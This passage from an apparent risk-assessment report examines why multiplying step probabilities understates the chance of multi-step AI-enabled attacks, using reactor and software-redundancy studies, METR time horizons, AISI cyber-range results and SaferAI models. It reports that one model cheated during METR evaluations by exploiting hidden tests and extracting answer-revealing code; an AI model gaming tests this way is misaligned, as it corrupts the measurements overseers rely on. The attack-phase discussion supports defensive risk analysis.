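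The shared causes of operator error in a reactor resemble an unknown capability, because each one affects many actions at once. A crew that misunderstands the state of the plant may dismiss evidence that would have prompted several separate responses. Distractions can also arrive faster than the crew can deal with them. In a review of 35 operating events, most involved between 6 and 12 small failures, none of them significant alone.

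Presley and colleagues also object to floors. Suppose two sequences each have a combined human error probability below 1 in 100,000, and the analyst raises both to that floor. The model treats them as separate, so the total is 2 in 100,000. If one cause, such as the heart attack, would defeat the crew in both sequences, the total should be 1 in 100,000. A floor also gives the same probability to a sequence with two or three chances to recover as to one with four or five, which can mislead the people who decide what operators should practise. For some plants, it also greatly increases computing time without changing the results much.

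A floor for AI harm chains would face the same objections if it were one fixed number. An assessor could instead use the lower limit set by a small chance of very high capability. A 1% chance that the system completes each step 80% of the time gives a floor of about 0.003 for five steps. This floor falls as the chain gets longer, and others can dispute the 1% because it is a claim about the system.

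### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers tried to copy hardware redundancy. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system takes a majority vote. If the programs failed independently, three or five mediocre programs would make a very reliable system.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show why this is unlikely to work as well as hoped, even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programmers who might have done the job whose program would fail on input x. Two programs drawn at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that users supply, the probability that both fail is

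E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

θ plays the part of λ for the valves and of p(C) for harm steps. The programs fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard, ignoring inputs that practically never occur. Eckhardt and Lee doubt that this holds in most applications, since most inputs cause no trouble and a few are difficult for many programmers.

They illustrate the point with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, where the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but because both coins are always under the same condition, they both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. They also warn that a low failure rate doesn't make programs independent, because independence depends on the variance of θ, not its average.

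In their main example, on about 99% of inputs no program fails, and on each of the rest between 1% and 10% of programs fail. The average program fails on about 200 inputs per million. A majority vote of five programs fails on about 2 per million, roughly 100 times fewer. If failures were independent, the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold. Getting below 1 failure per billion inputs would take 17 programs, rather than the five calculated under independence.

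For two programs drawn from this population, R is about 145, although no input causes more than a tenth of the programmers to make an error. R is this large because hard inputs are rare. Eckhardt and Lee chose these proportions for illustration because they had little data on how difficulty varies.

They also find that a few very hard inputs limit what redundancy can achieve. A vote tends to give the wrong answer on any input that more than half of the programmers get wrong, however many programs take part. In one of their examples, adding programs can never bring the failure rate below 5 per million. In another, the failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises when more are added. The risk from long harm chains likewise depends mostly on the upper tail of the capability distribution.

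### Different methods can reduce joint failure

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*. Eckhardt and Lee draw every program from one population, so all programs have the same θ. Littlewood and Miller let teams use different development methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures, and each method then has its own pattern of hard inputs. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, the probability that both fail is

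E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be smaller than the variance within either method, and it can be negative. Suppose that, in the coin example, a second type of coin lands tails with probability 0.6 under the first condition and 0.4 under the second. Two coins of the same type both land tails with probability 0.26. For one coin of each type, the probability is 0.24, which is below the 0.25 that independence would give.

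A mixed pair also fails together no more often than an A pair and a B pair do on average. For any input, θ_A × θ_B is at most (θ_A² + θ_B²)/2, because the difference is (θ_A − θ_B)²/2, which is never negative. The inequality still holds after averaging over inputs. An engineer who has no reason to prefer either method should therefore use one program from each.

R is lower for a harm chain whose steps depend on different skills for the same reason.

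### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

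Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one program to fail, and two of those caused eight to fail.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on only about 130 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

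R can also be calculated from the counts. The average program failed on about 700 inputs per million. For two programs picked at random, multiplying that rate by itself gives about 0.5 joint failures per million inputs. The average over every pair in the experiment is 13, so R is about 27. For three programs, R is about 3,200. The calculations for harm chains predict this kind of increase when one more step shares the same hidden quantity.

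Redundancy still helped. A majority vote of three of these programs, averaged over all possible trios, would fail on about 37 inputs per million, 19 times fewer than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 480-fold. These figures come from one problem and one group of student programmers, so they are a poor guide to the size of R elsewhere, but they show that people who work separately can produce results that are far from independent.

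### What carries over to AI harm chains

The algebra is the same whether the inputs to an AND gate are safeguards that fail or attack steps that succeed.

| | Reactor valves | Redundant software | AI harm chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events at the AND gate | Valves fail | Programs give wrong answers | Attack steps succeed |
| Shared quantity | Failure probability of that type of valve | Difficulty of the input | Capability of the system |
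| Does it change from one trial to the next? | No | Yes | Not while the attacker uses the same system |
| R for two events | 7 in the NRC example | 27 in the experiment | 6.7 in the ransom attack |

The error is harder to observe with AI systems than with redundant software. In software, difficulty changes with every input, so a million tests of the same programs reveal the coincident failures. But an AI system's capability stays the same from one attempt to the next, so someone who ran the ransom attack a million times with one system would find that the steps succeed independently. The dependence between steps would show up only in a comparison of many systems of different capability. In this respect an AI system resembles a type of valve, whose failure probability is fixed but unknown.

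Valve analysts become less uncertain over time, because each year of operation adds records that make the shared estimate more precise and move R for a pair of valves towards 1. A new AI system may be more capable than any of its predecessors, so records from older systems are less informative about it than last year's valve failures are about this year's. There are also no records of the complete chain for a harm that has never happened. Reactor analysts have the same difficulty with core damage, but they can estimate the probabilities of the basic events from thousands of component tests.

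The shared quantity also works in the attacker's favour. Reactor and software designers choose their own safeguards, so they can buy valves from different manufacturers or give programming teams different methods, but defenders against an AI system don't choose the attack steps. An attacker can choose a route that one capable system can mostly complete alone, and give any step it does badly to a person or another tool. Defenders can still apply Littlewood and Miller's result by combining safeguards that depend on different things, such as a physical access control that programming skill can't get past.

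## Measurement: how uncertain AI capability is, and how whole chains compare with their steps

Reactor analysts know roughly how uncertain they are about a valve because they have years of failure records. The closest equivalent for AI capability is the *time horizon* that METR (2026), a research non-profit, estimates for new AI models. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. An assessor can use the horizon as the capability number in the earlier calculations, and METR's interval around it as a first estimate of the spread.

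### The intervals around METR's estimates

METR's tasks keep becoming too easy to measure new models well. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. Even so, its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a lower bound of 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, is much less certain. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. Some of its submissions contained exploits that revealed hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard rule, 71 hours if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts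 them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

An assessor needs the slope of the logistic curve to convert these intervals into s, the spread in logits. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, the 50% horizon is about 10.7 times the 80% horizon. Going from a 50% to an 80% chance takes 1.39 logits, so each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.41 logits, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The table applies this slope to every model and assumes that the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve, with each interval covering 95% of it. The last column gives R for five steps, each with a marginal probability of 0.1.

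| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Spread in logits (s) | R, five steps at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 75 to 350 min | 0.23 | 1.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | 1.0 | about 80 |

If METR's standard interval were the assessor's only source of uncertainty, multiplying the average probabilities of five steps would give about half the true probability of the whole chain. Discarding the cheating attempts raises the error to a factor of about 80, mainly because it leaves METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The choice of scoring rule therefore matters much more than sampling error under the standard rule. METR leans towards the low end of the capability estimates,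 because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggest that Sol is not far beyond the state of the art.

Cybersecurity tests have run into the same limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes its time horizons in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solves all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The tasks are also too short to show how sharply the models' reliability falls as tasks get longer, so the slope of the curve is uncertain as well as its position, and s depends on both.

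None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty about how much computing the attacker buys. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens for each benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. An attacker's budget affects every step of the attack, so uncertainty about it raises R, as uncertainty about the model does. An assessor can reduce this uncertainty by assuming a generous budget. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which is trivial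 compared with a ransom.

### An illustration with 40-hour steps

Suppose an attacker uses GPT-5.6 Sol for a chain of steps that would each take an expert 40 hours. The assessor cannot decide how to treat the cheating, so they give equal weight to horizons of 11.3 and 270 hours. With the slope from Claude Opus 4.5, Sol completes a 40-hour step with probability 0.32 if its horizon is 11.3 hours and 0.75 if it is 270 hours. The marginal probability is 0.54.

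For five steps, the true probability is the average of 0.32⁵ and 0.75⁵, or about 0.12, while the product of the marginals is 0.045, so their ratio R is about 2.7. For ten steps, the two probabilities are about 0.03 and 0.002, and R is about 14. The table shows how R depends on the length of the steps.

| Length of each step | Success if horizon is 11.3 h | Success if horizon is 270 h | R for 5 steps | R for 10 steps |
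|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.55 | 0.89 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 40 hours | 0.32 | 0.75 | 2.7 | 14 |
| 160 hours | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.3 | 36 |

R is modest despite the large disagreement about capability. The two horizons differ by a factor of 24, but the curve is so shallow that the probability of a 40-hour step rises only from about a third to three quarters. For a step as specific as exploiting one known flaw, the curve is probably steeper and R larger.

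The equal weights are also questionable, since METR believes that Sol's capabilities are not far beyond those of other leading models. If the assessor gives the 270-hour horizon a weight of only 20%, the true probability of completing five steps falls from 0.12 to 0.05, but R rises from 2.7 to 4.5. For ten steps, R rises from 14 to about 90. R rises because a less likely high-capability case contributes less to each step's average probability but still accounts for nearly all of the chance of completing the chain.

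The illustration also assumes that harm steps resemble METR's software tasks, that the slope for Opus 4.5 holds for Sol and for tasks longer than most in the suite, and that the steps are independent once the horizon is known. The last two assumptions are guesses. If reliability falls faster than the curve implies on tasks longer than METR has tested, the marginals would be lower and R higher.

### One capability or several skills

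All these calculations use one capability number, which is reasonable only if a system that is good at one step tends to be good at the others. McFadyen and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They counted the tasks that each model solved in at least two separate attempts on six benchmarks covering software engineering, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. Later models solved more tasks on all six, so every response curve rises.

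The curves rise at different rates, though. The estimated gain per model generation was about 18 times larger on FrontierMath than on SWE-Bench Pro. A harm step that depended on model generation as weakly as SWE-Bench Pro scores do would add little to R.

Progress has been similarly fast in two related fields. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using METR's data.

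Comparing models released at different times can exaggerate how much capability is shared across skills. Later models are better at almost everything, so any comparison that spans two years will show skills rising together. An assessor who knows a system's release date has already accounted for most of this trend. The remaining question is whether a system that is unusually good at one skill *for its release date* is also unusually good at the others.

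Mythos Preview exceeded the earlier trend on AISI's narrow cyber tasks and made the largest advance on its long attack simulations. On Epoch AI's index of several cyber benchmarks, it was about seven months ahead of trend, compared with two to three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But Anterola and colleagues argue that cyber capability has more than one dimension, because Mythos Preview is well ahead at developing exploits while its advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget is less clear.

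AISI also tested models whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but only matches the older Opus 4.5 on long attack simulations. DeepSeek V4-Pro matches Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but falls below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the simulation AISI reports in detail. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. Still, both models do worse on long chains than their narrow scores suggest, so sustaining a long attack seems to be partly a separate skill.

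If harm steps behave like benchmarks, much of the uncertainty about them is not shared between steps and does not raise R. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a scatter of about 0.45 logits, which is larger than the 0.31-logit spread implied by METR's standard interval for Sol. An assessor whose only shared uncertainty came from that interval would be less certain about how each step differs from the general pattern than about the model's overall capability.

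### "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack

Testing the theory directly requires a complete chain that AI systems have attempted. The best public example is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI built. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has four subnets and about 20 machines. The AI system starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database.

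The steps McFadyen and colleagues describe fall into nine milestones. They include mapping the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering software. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. When the model's working memory fills up, the software replaces the older part of the record with a summary so the run can continue.

The last column of the table gives the exact 95% interval for the completion rate, calculated from the number of runs.

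| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete attacks | 95% interval for completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 (at 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 5 at the full budget | 0 to 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 0.03 to 0.65 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
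| Mythos Preview, newer version | high, but below 32 | 6 of 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 |

The published counts for GPT-5.5 differ. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 completions in 10 attempts, citing AISI's first announcement, and Anterola and colleagues take the same number from OpenAI's documentation. In May, AISI gave 3 in 10. The interval in the table covers both counts, and chance alone could easily produce the difference.

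Mythos Preview has two rows because AISI tested two versions of it. The first completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The newer one completed it in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues list the first version's average of 22 steps next to the newer version's 6 completions.

### What ten runs can show

With completions and average steps from the same runs, an assessor can check a simple model of the chain. Suppose the earlier version of Mythos Preview has the same chance q of completing every step, independently of the others, and a run ends at its first failure. Three completions in ten suggest that q³² = 0.3, so q is about 0.963. The expected number of steps is then

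q + q² + … + q³² ≈ 18.

The reported average is 22 steps, so the runs got further than this model predicts. The ten runs completed 220 steps in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 17.7 steps before they stopped, while the constant-chance model predicts about 12.4.

Run-to-run differences in performance would have had the opposite effect. If some runs had started with a bad plan that spoiled every later step, many failures would have come early and the average would have been below 18. An average above 18 suggests that most steps are easy for this model and that a few hard ones stop it. This fits what Anterola and colleagues report from Folkerts and colleagues, who introduced the simulation and found that the bottlenecks were in moving between machines and getting the data out.

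The evidence is weak, however. Under the constant-chance model, the average of seven failed runs has a standard error of about 3.4 steps, so a gap of 5.3 steps is about 1.6 standard errors. With 35 runs and the same averages, the gap would be about 3 standard errors. Claude Opus 4.6's results point the same way. It averaged 16 steps and completed none of its ten runs. A constant chance per step that gives the same average would produce about two completions in ten runs, and would produce none about 9% of the time.

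Mixing up the two versions of Mythos Preview reverses the conclusion. Six completions in ten runs imply an expected 25 steps, more than the reported 22. The four failed runs would then have averaged only 7 steps, which would look like evidence that runs either go well throughout or fail early.

Neither comparison can show whether the steps are independent given capability. A run reaches step 18 only after completing step 17, so the results show what share of the runs that reached each step also completed it. By the chain rule, multiplying those shares gives the exact completion rate, whether or not the steps are independent. Steps that differ in difficulty could be independent and still produce an average of 22 steps with 3 full completions. To test for independence, AISI would have to start some runs partway through the attack and compare them with runs that reached the same point on their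 own.

The results are also weak evidence about small differences between models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same true completion rate, a gap at least as large as 3 completions against 6, in ten runs each, would arise about a quarter of the time. Better evidence that the newer version is stronger comes from AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it completed 3 times in 10 and the earlier version could not complete.

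Differences between models matter more for R than differences between runs. Suppose the assessor doesn't know which model an attacker has and gives equal weight to Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the earlier Mythos Preview. Each model gets the constant chance per step that reproduces its average number of completed steps: 0.923, 0.953 and 0.976 respectively. The chance of completing all 32 steps, averaged over the models, is 0.25. Raising the average chance per step to the 32nd power gives 0.20, so R is 1.3. Adding GPT-4o, with a chance of about 0.63 per step, as a fourth equally likely model raises R to 16. These figures rely on the constant-chance model, which predicts too many completions for Opus 4.6, but they show how R falls when the assessor can rule out some of the possible models.

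### A multiplied chain and a measured one

Anterola and colleagues estimate the chance of a complete corporate network attack in two ways. One takes a success probability for each phase of the attack from an earlier risk model and multiplies them:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084.

The phases, in order, are initial access, execution, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines, collecting data, extracting it, and causing the damage or collecting the money. The other estimate is the newer Mythos Preview's completion rate on "The Last Ones", 0.60. Anterola and colleagues note that the two estimates differ roughly sevenfold, leave the reason open, and use the measured figure to calculate harm.

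This sevenfold gap is in the direction expected if R exceeds 1, but it does not measure R. R compares two averages over the assessor's uncertainty about capability, whereas 0.60 is the result for one known model. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months earlier, the same product of 0.084 is higher than the observed rate of 0 in 10. Someone who made the comparison in March 2026 would have found no sign that multiplying understates the risk.

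Other differences between the two estimates explain part of the gap. The simulation starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, so the first factor of 0.60 does not belong in the comparison. It ends when the system has the data, so the last factor of 0.80 probably doesn't belong either. The phase estimates also come from a scenario about ransomware against a smaller company, where the hardest phases are different. To see how much this matters, Anterola and colleagues varied the probabilities of the two phases that are bottlenecks in "The Last Ones", up to 0.80 for moving between machines and 0.95 for getting the data out. The table applies these changes in turn.

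| Change to the multiplied chain | Product | Measured 0.60 ÷ product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 7.2 |
| Leave out initial access | 0.14 | 4.3 |
| Also leave out the final phase | 0.17 | 3.4 |
| Also use the highest values for the two bottleneck phases | 0.24 | 2.5 |

The last product is just below 0.26, the lower end of the interval for 6 completions in 10, but well within the interval for the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

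Defenders could account for much of the remaining gap. AISI stresses that its simulations have no active defenders or defensive software, and that systems are not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. The phase estimates describe attacks on real companies, where someone may notice the intrusion. Without the first and last phases, the product of these estimates is 0.17. If an attacker who would otherwise succeed had a 78% chance of escaping detection at each of the five remaining phases, that alone would reduce 0.60 to 0.17.

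The experts may also have had a weaker AI system in mind. The phase estimates date from 2025, before any model had completed the simulation. For the whole five-phase chain to have a probability of 0.60, the phases would need to average about 0.90 each, instead of the 0.70 implied by the estimates. That increase is plausible for a model well ahead of its predecessors.

The remaining explanation is correlation between the steps, but the ceiling on R limits how much it can contribute. The whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely step, which here is execution at 0.50, so the published phase probabilities allow an R of at most 6. Correlation alone therefore can't produce a sevenfold gap. At least one phase estimate must be too low for the newer Mythos Preview in this simulation, unless its 6 completions in 10 were lucky, which the wide interval allows. Without the first and last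 phases, R is at most 2.9.

Correlation explains none of the gap if the phase estimates are true conditional probabilities, as Anterola and colleagues define them, but it could explain some of it if they are marginal probabilities. The data are not enough to separate any effect of correlation from the effects of the scenario, the missing defenders and the assumed capability, so the sevenfold gap is not a measurement of R.

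### How to measure R directly

To measure R, an evaluator would have to test the same models, in the same environment, on single phases and on the whole chain. Each single-phase test would start with the network as it would be if all the earlier phases had succeeded. For one model, comparing the whole-chain success rate with the product of the single-phase rates tests whether the phases are independent given capability. Repeating this for several models, and weighting each by how likely an attacker is to have it, gives R.

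The cost would be manageable. An evaluator needs about 80 runs to estimate a success rate near 0.7 to within 0.1. Testing five phases and the whole chain would take 480 runs per model, or about $41,000 at AISI's price for the Opus models if every run used the full 100 million tokens. Single-phase runs should cost much less.

A single model might complete a whole chain less often than the product of its step probabilities implies. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security capabilities, says its benchmark *CyScenarioBench* is needed because models often handle individual tasks well but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are consistent with this claim. Suppose a model completes each of five phases 90% of the time when tested separately, but loses track of the attack 10% of the time at each of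 the four transitions. The product of the phase probabilities is 0.59, but the true chance of completing the chain is 0.39.

When an assessor doesn't know which model the attacker has, the need to keep track of a long attack works like an additional harm step. If the ability to do so improves with general capability, this requirement makes the whole attack less likely but also raises R, as any extra step that depends on capability does.

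## Published AI risk models: what their probabilities are conditioned on

A published AI risk model may understate risk if the experts averaged each step's probability over everything the AI system might be able to do, instead of estimating it at a fixed capability level. The most detailed published step estimates come from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management.

### How SaferAI's models work

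*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI calculates the annual harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The probability that an attempt succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each step. SaferAI takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, and keeps a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack.

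The experts estimate how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step if it had full access to a hypothetical AI system. This system solves a particular benchmark task, and everything easier, more than nine times out of ten, and usually fails at anything harder. The experts repeat the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, taken from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. Each estimate is also meant to assume that the previous step succeeded.

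Each probability is conditional on a benchmark level, on the previous step, and on a scenario that fixes the type of attacker, the type of target and the method of attack. Someone who doesn't know how an AI system would score can assign a probability to each benchmark level, and the simulation then multiplies the step probabilities within each level before averaging across levels. The published results instead use two fixed benchmark settings, the best performance as of late 2025 and "saturation", where the system can do the hardest tasks. The first setting combines Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on Cybench with an OpenAI coding agent's result on BountyBench, so no single system matches it.

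### The ransomware scenario

In SaferAI's best-documented scenario, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data and encrypts its files. The table gives the probability of each step without AI and with the best AI of late 2025. The probabilities without AI come from incident data and expert review, and those with AI come from language models that SaferAI prompted to answer as cybersecurity experts.

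| Step | Without AI: best estimate | Without AI: 90% range | With AI: most likely value | With AI: 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.18 to 0.93 |
| Running malicious code | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.10 to 0.92 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.18 to 0.95 |
| Mapping the network | 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
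| Moving between machines | 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.86 |
| Collecting data | 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| Getting the data out | 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| Encrypting files and disabling backups | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 to 0.93 |
| **Product** | **0.064** | | **0.11** | |

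SaferAI also gives a 0.30 probability that the victim pays, which would reduce the first product from 0.064 to 0.019. As a rough check on the scenario, it multiplies 10 groups by 200 attempts per group, a 0.064 probability of success per attempt and $0.8 million per success, which gives about $102 million a year.

These products are calculated from the most likely value of each step, not its average. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* warns that combining such values is statistically unsound, so SaferAI's main results come from a simulation that fits a distribution to each estimate.

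Each step is quite likely, which limits the error from multiplying their probabilities. The true probability without AI cannot exceed that of the least likely step, 0.50, which is 7.8 times the product of 0.064. To save expert time, SaferAI does not ask how AI changes steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, which leaves five technical steps that depend on the AI system. If the other four steps are independent of everything else, R is at most 4.6.

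### What drawing from one expert captures

In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and takes every value from that expert's answers. This preserves part of the dependence between steps. An expert who thinks a high benchmark score implies a dangerous system will probably give high values for all the steps, and the simulation multiplies these values together.

Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.3 for each of five steps and another gives 0.7. Averaging their estimates first gives 0.5 per step and 0.031 for the whole chain. SaferAI's procedure multiplies each expert's five probabilities together and then averages the two products, which gives 0.085.

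The procedure accounts for disagreement between experts but not for each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose the first expert's 0.3 is an average, because they think the system's real capability makes the probability of every step either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chances of each. The second expert is similarly split between 0.5 and 0.9. Neither has adjusted their estimates for later steps to reflect what success at earlier steps would reveal about capability.

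| Order of calculation | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| Average the experts at each step, then multiply | 0.031 |
| Multiply within each expert, then average | 0.085 |
| Multiply within each expert and capability level, then average | 0.16 |

SaferAI's procedure recovers a factor of 2.7 in this example and leaves a factor of 1.9. How much it recovers in practice depends on how much the experts disagree. SaferAI approached 43 human experts for the ransomware scenario, and nine made estimates. For the other eight scenarios, it asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones, perhaps because the five personas were too similar. Drawing from one simulated expert at a time therefore captures less of the uncertainty that the steps share.

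### What the design loses

An expert may doubt whether success on benchmark puzzles carries over to real company networks. If it does, every step is easier. The simulation doesn't capture this shared uncertainty about real capability at a given benchmark score, because it draws each step's value separately from the expert's distribution for that step.

Murray and colleagues name two ways to keep the dependence between steps. One is a common parent node, an extra variable such as the attacker's skill that influences several steps. The other is a copula, a function that joins separate distributions with a chosen degree of correlation. They left both out of the cyber example for simplicity. They later write that the method handles shared causes with common parents, but in the cyber models only the benchmark scores serve as common parents.

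The average can be right even with separate draws. If each expert correctly raised their estimate for every step to reflect what the earlier successes reveal, the product of the averages is exact by the chain rule. But the spread would still be too narrow, which matters because SaferAI wants to support statements such as being 90% confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

Suppose an expert's median estimate for each of five steps is 0.5, with a 90% range of 0.31 to 0.82, and the uncertainty is lognormal. If the uncertainties are independent, the 90% range for the whole chain is about 0.01 to 0.09. If they all come from one shared source, the range is about 0.003 to 0.37. The chance that the chain's probability exceeds 0.1 is about 4% in the first case and 22% in the second.

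The wording of the questions makes it doubtful that the estimates include such an update. The simulated experts are told that success at a step varies between attempts with the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and are asked for the average over all attempts. That average is marginal over skill and defences, which affect every step. If each step succeeds 90% of the time against the weaker half of targets and 30% against the stronger half, the average is 0.6, and multiplying it across five steps gives 0.078. The true probability of completing all five steps is 0.30, because an attacker who gets through the early steps has probably found a weak target. Given success at the first step, the correct estimate for the second is 0.75. The prompt has a place for each step's assumptions, which could include earlier successes, but its main question is only about the step itself.

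SaferAI also conditions each estimate on only the previous step, whereas the chain rule requires conditioning on all the earlier steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* justifies this on the grounds that the attack fails if any tactic fails, but that isn't sufficient on its own. The shortcut is exact if each step can succeed only after all the earlier ones have, since the previous step's success then implies the others. But the order in SaferAI's formula need not be the order of the attack, and completing one tactic is weaker evidence of an attacker's skill than completing four.

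Even so, conditioning each step on the previous one alone removes most of the error. With the Beta(0.5, 4.5) beliefs used earlier, multiplying five marginals of 0.1 gave a figure 195 times too low. This shortcut gives 0.1 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.0004, which is only 5 times too low.

Using two benchmarks creates a further gap. In the ransomware scenario, the first three steps depend on BountyBench, while moving between machines and encrypting files depend on Cybench. The two scores are separate inputs to the model, so if a user put a probability distribution on each, the simulation would draw them independently, as if a system's skill at one were unrelated to its skill at the other. Splitting the four-step ransom attack between two unrelated skills reduced R from 440 to 45, and the simulation would not capture that difference.

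Murray and colleagues also only partly model the dependence between their four main factors. They acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the probability of success, although more people would presumably attack if attacks worked more often.

### When a product can be exact and still neglect correlation

Anterola and colleagues use the same overall structure for each type of attack, then add the results across types. They call their product of phase probabilities the chain rule, but they also write that the model neglects correlation between stages. These statements can both be true if the formula is the chain rule but the numbers entered into it are marginal probabilities.

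Another possible reading is that the phase probabilities are properly conditional and the neglected correlation is between the errors in the estimates. If the estimate for one phase is too high, the others may be too high for the same reason. Ignoring this correlation makes the result look more certain than it is but does not change the assessor's best estimate.

Where the numbers come from helps decide between these readings. For the ransomware pathway, Anterola and colleagues use seven of the nine values that SaferAI estimated for attackers without AI. They leave out network mapping and remote control of the malware, so their product is 0.084 (the figure that fell far short of the measured 0.60), compared with SaferAI's 0.064.

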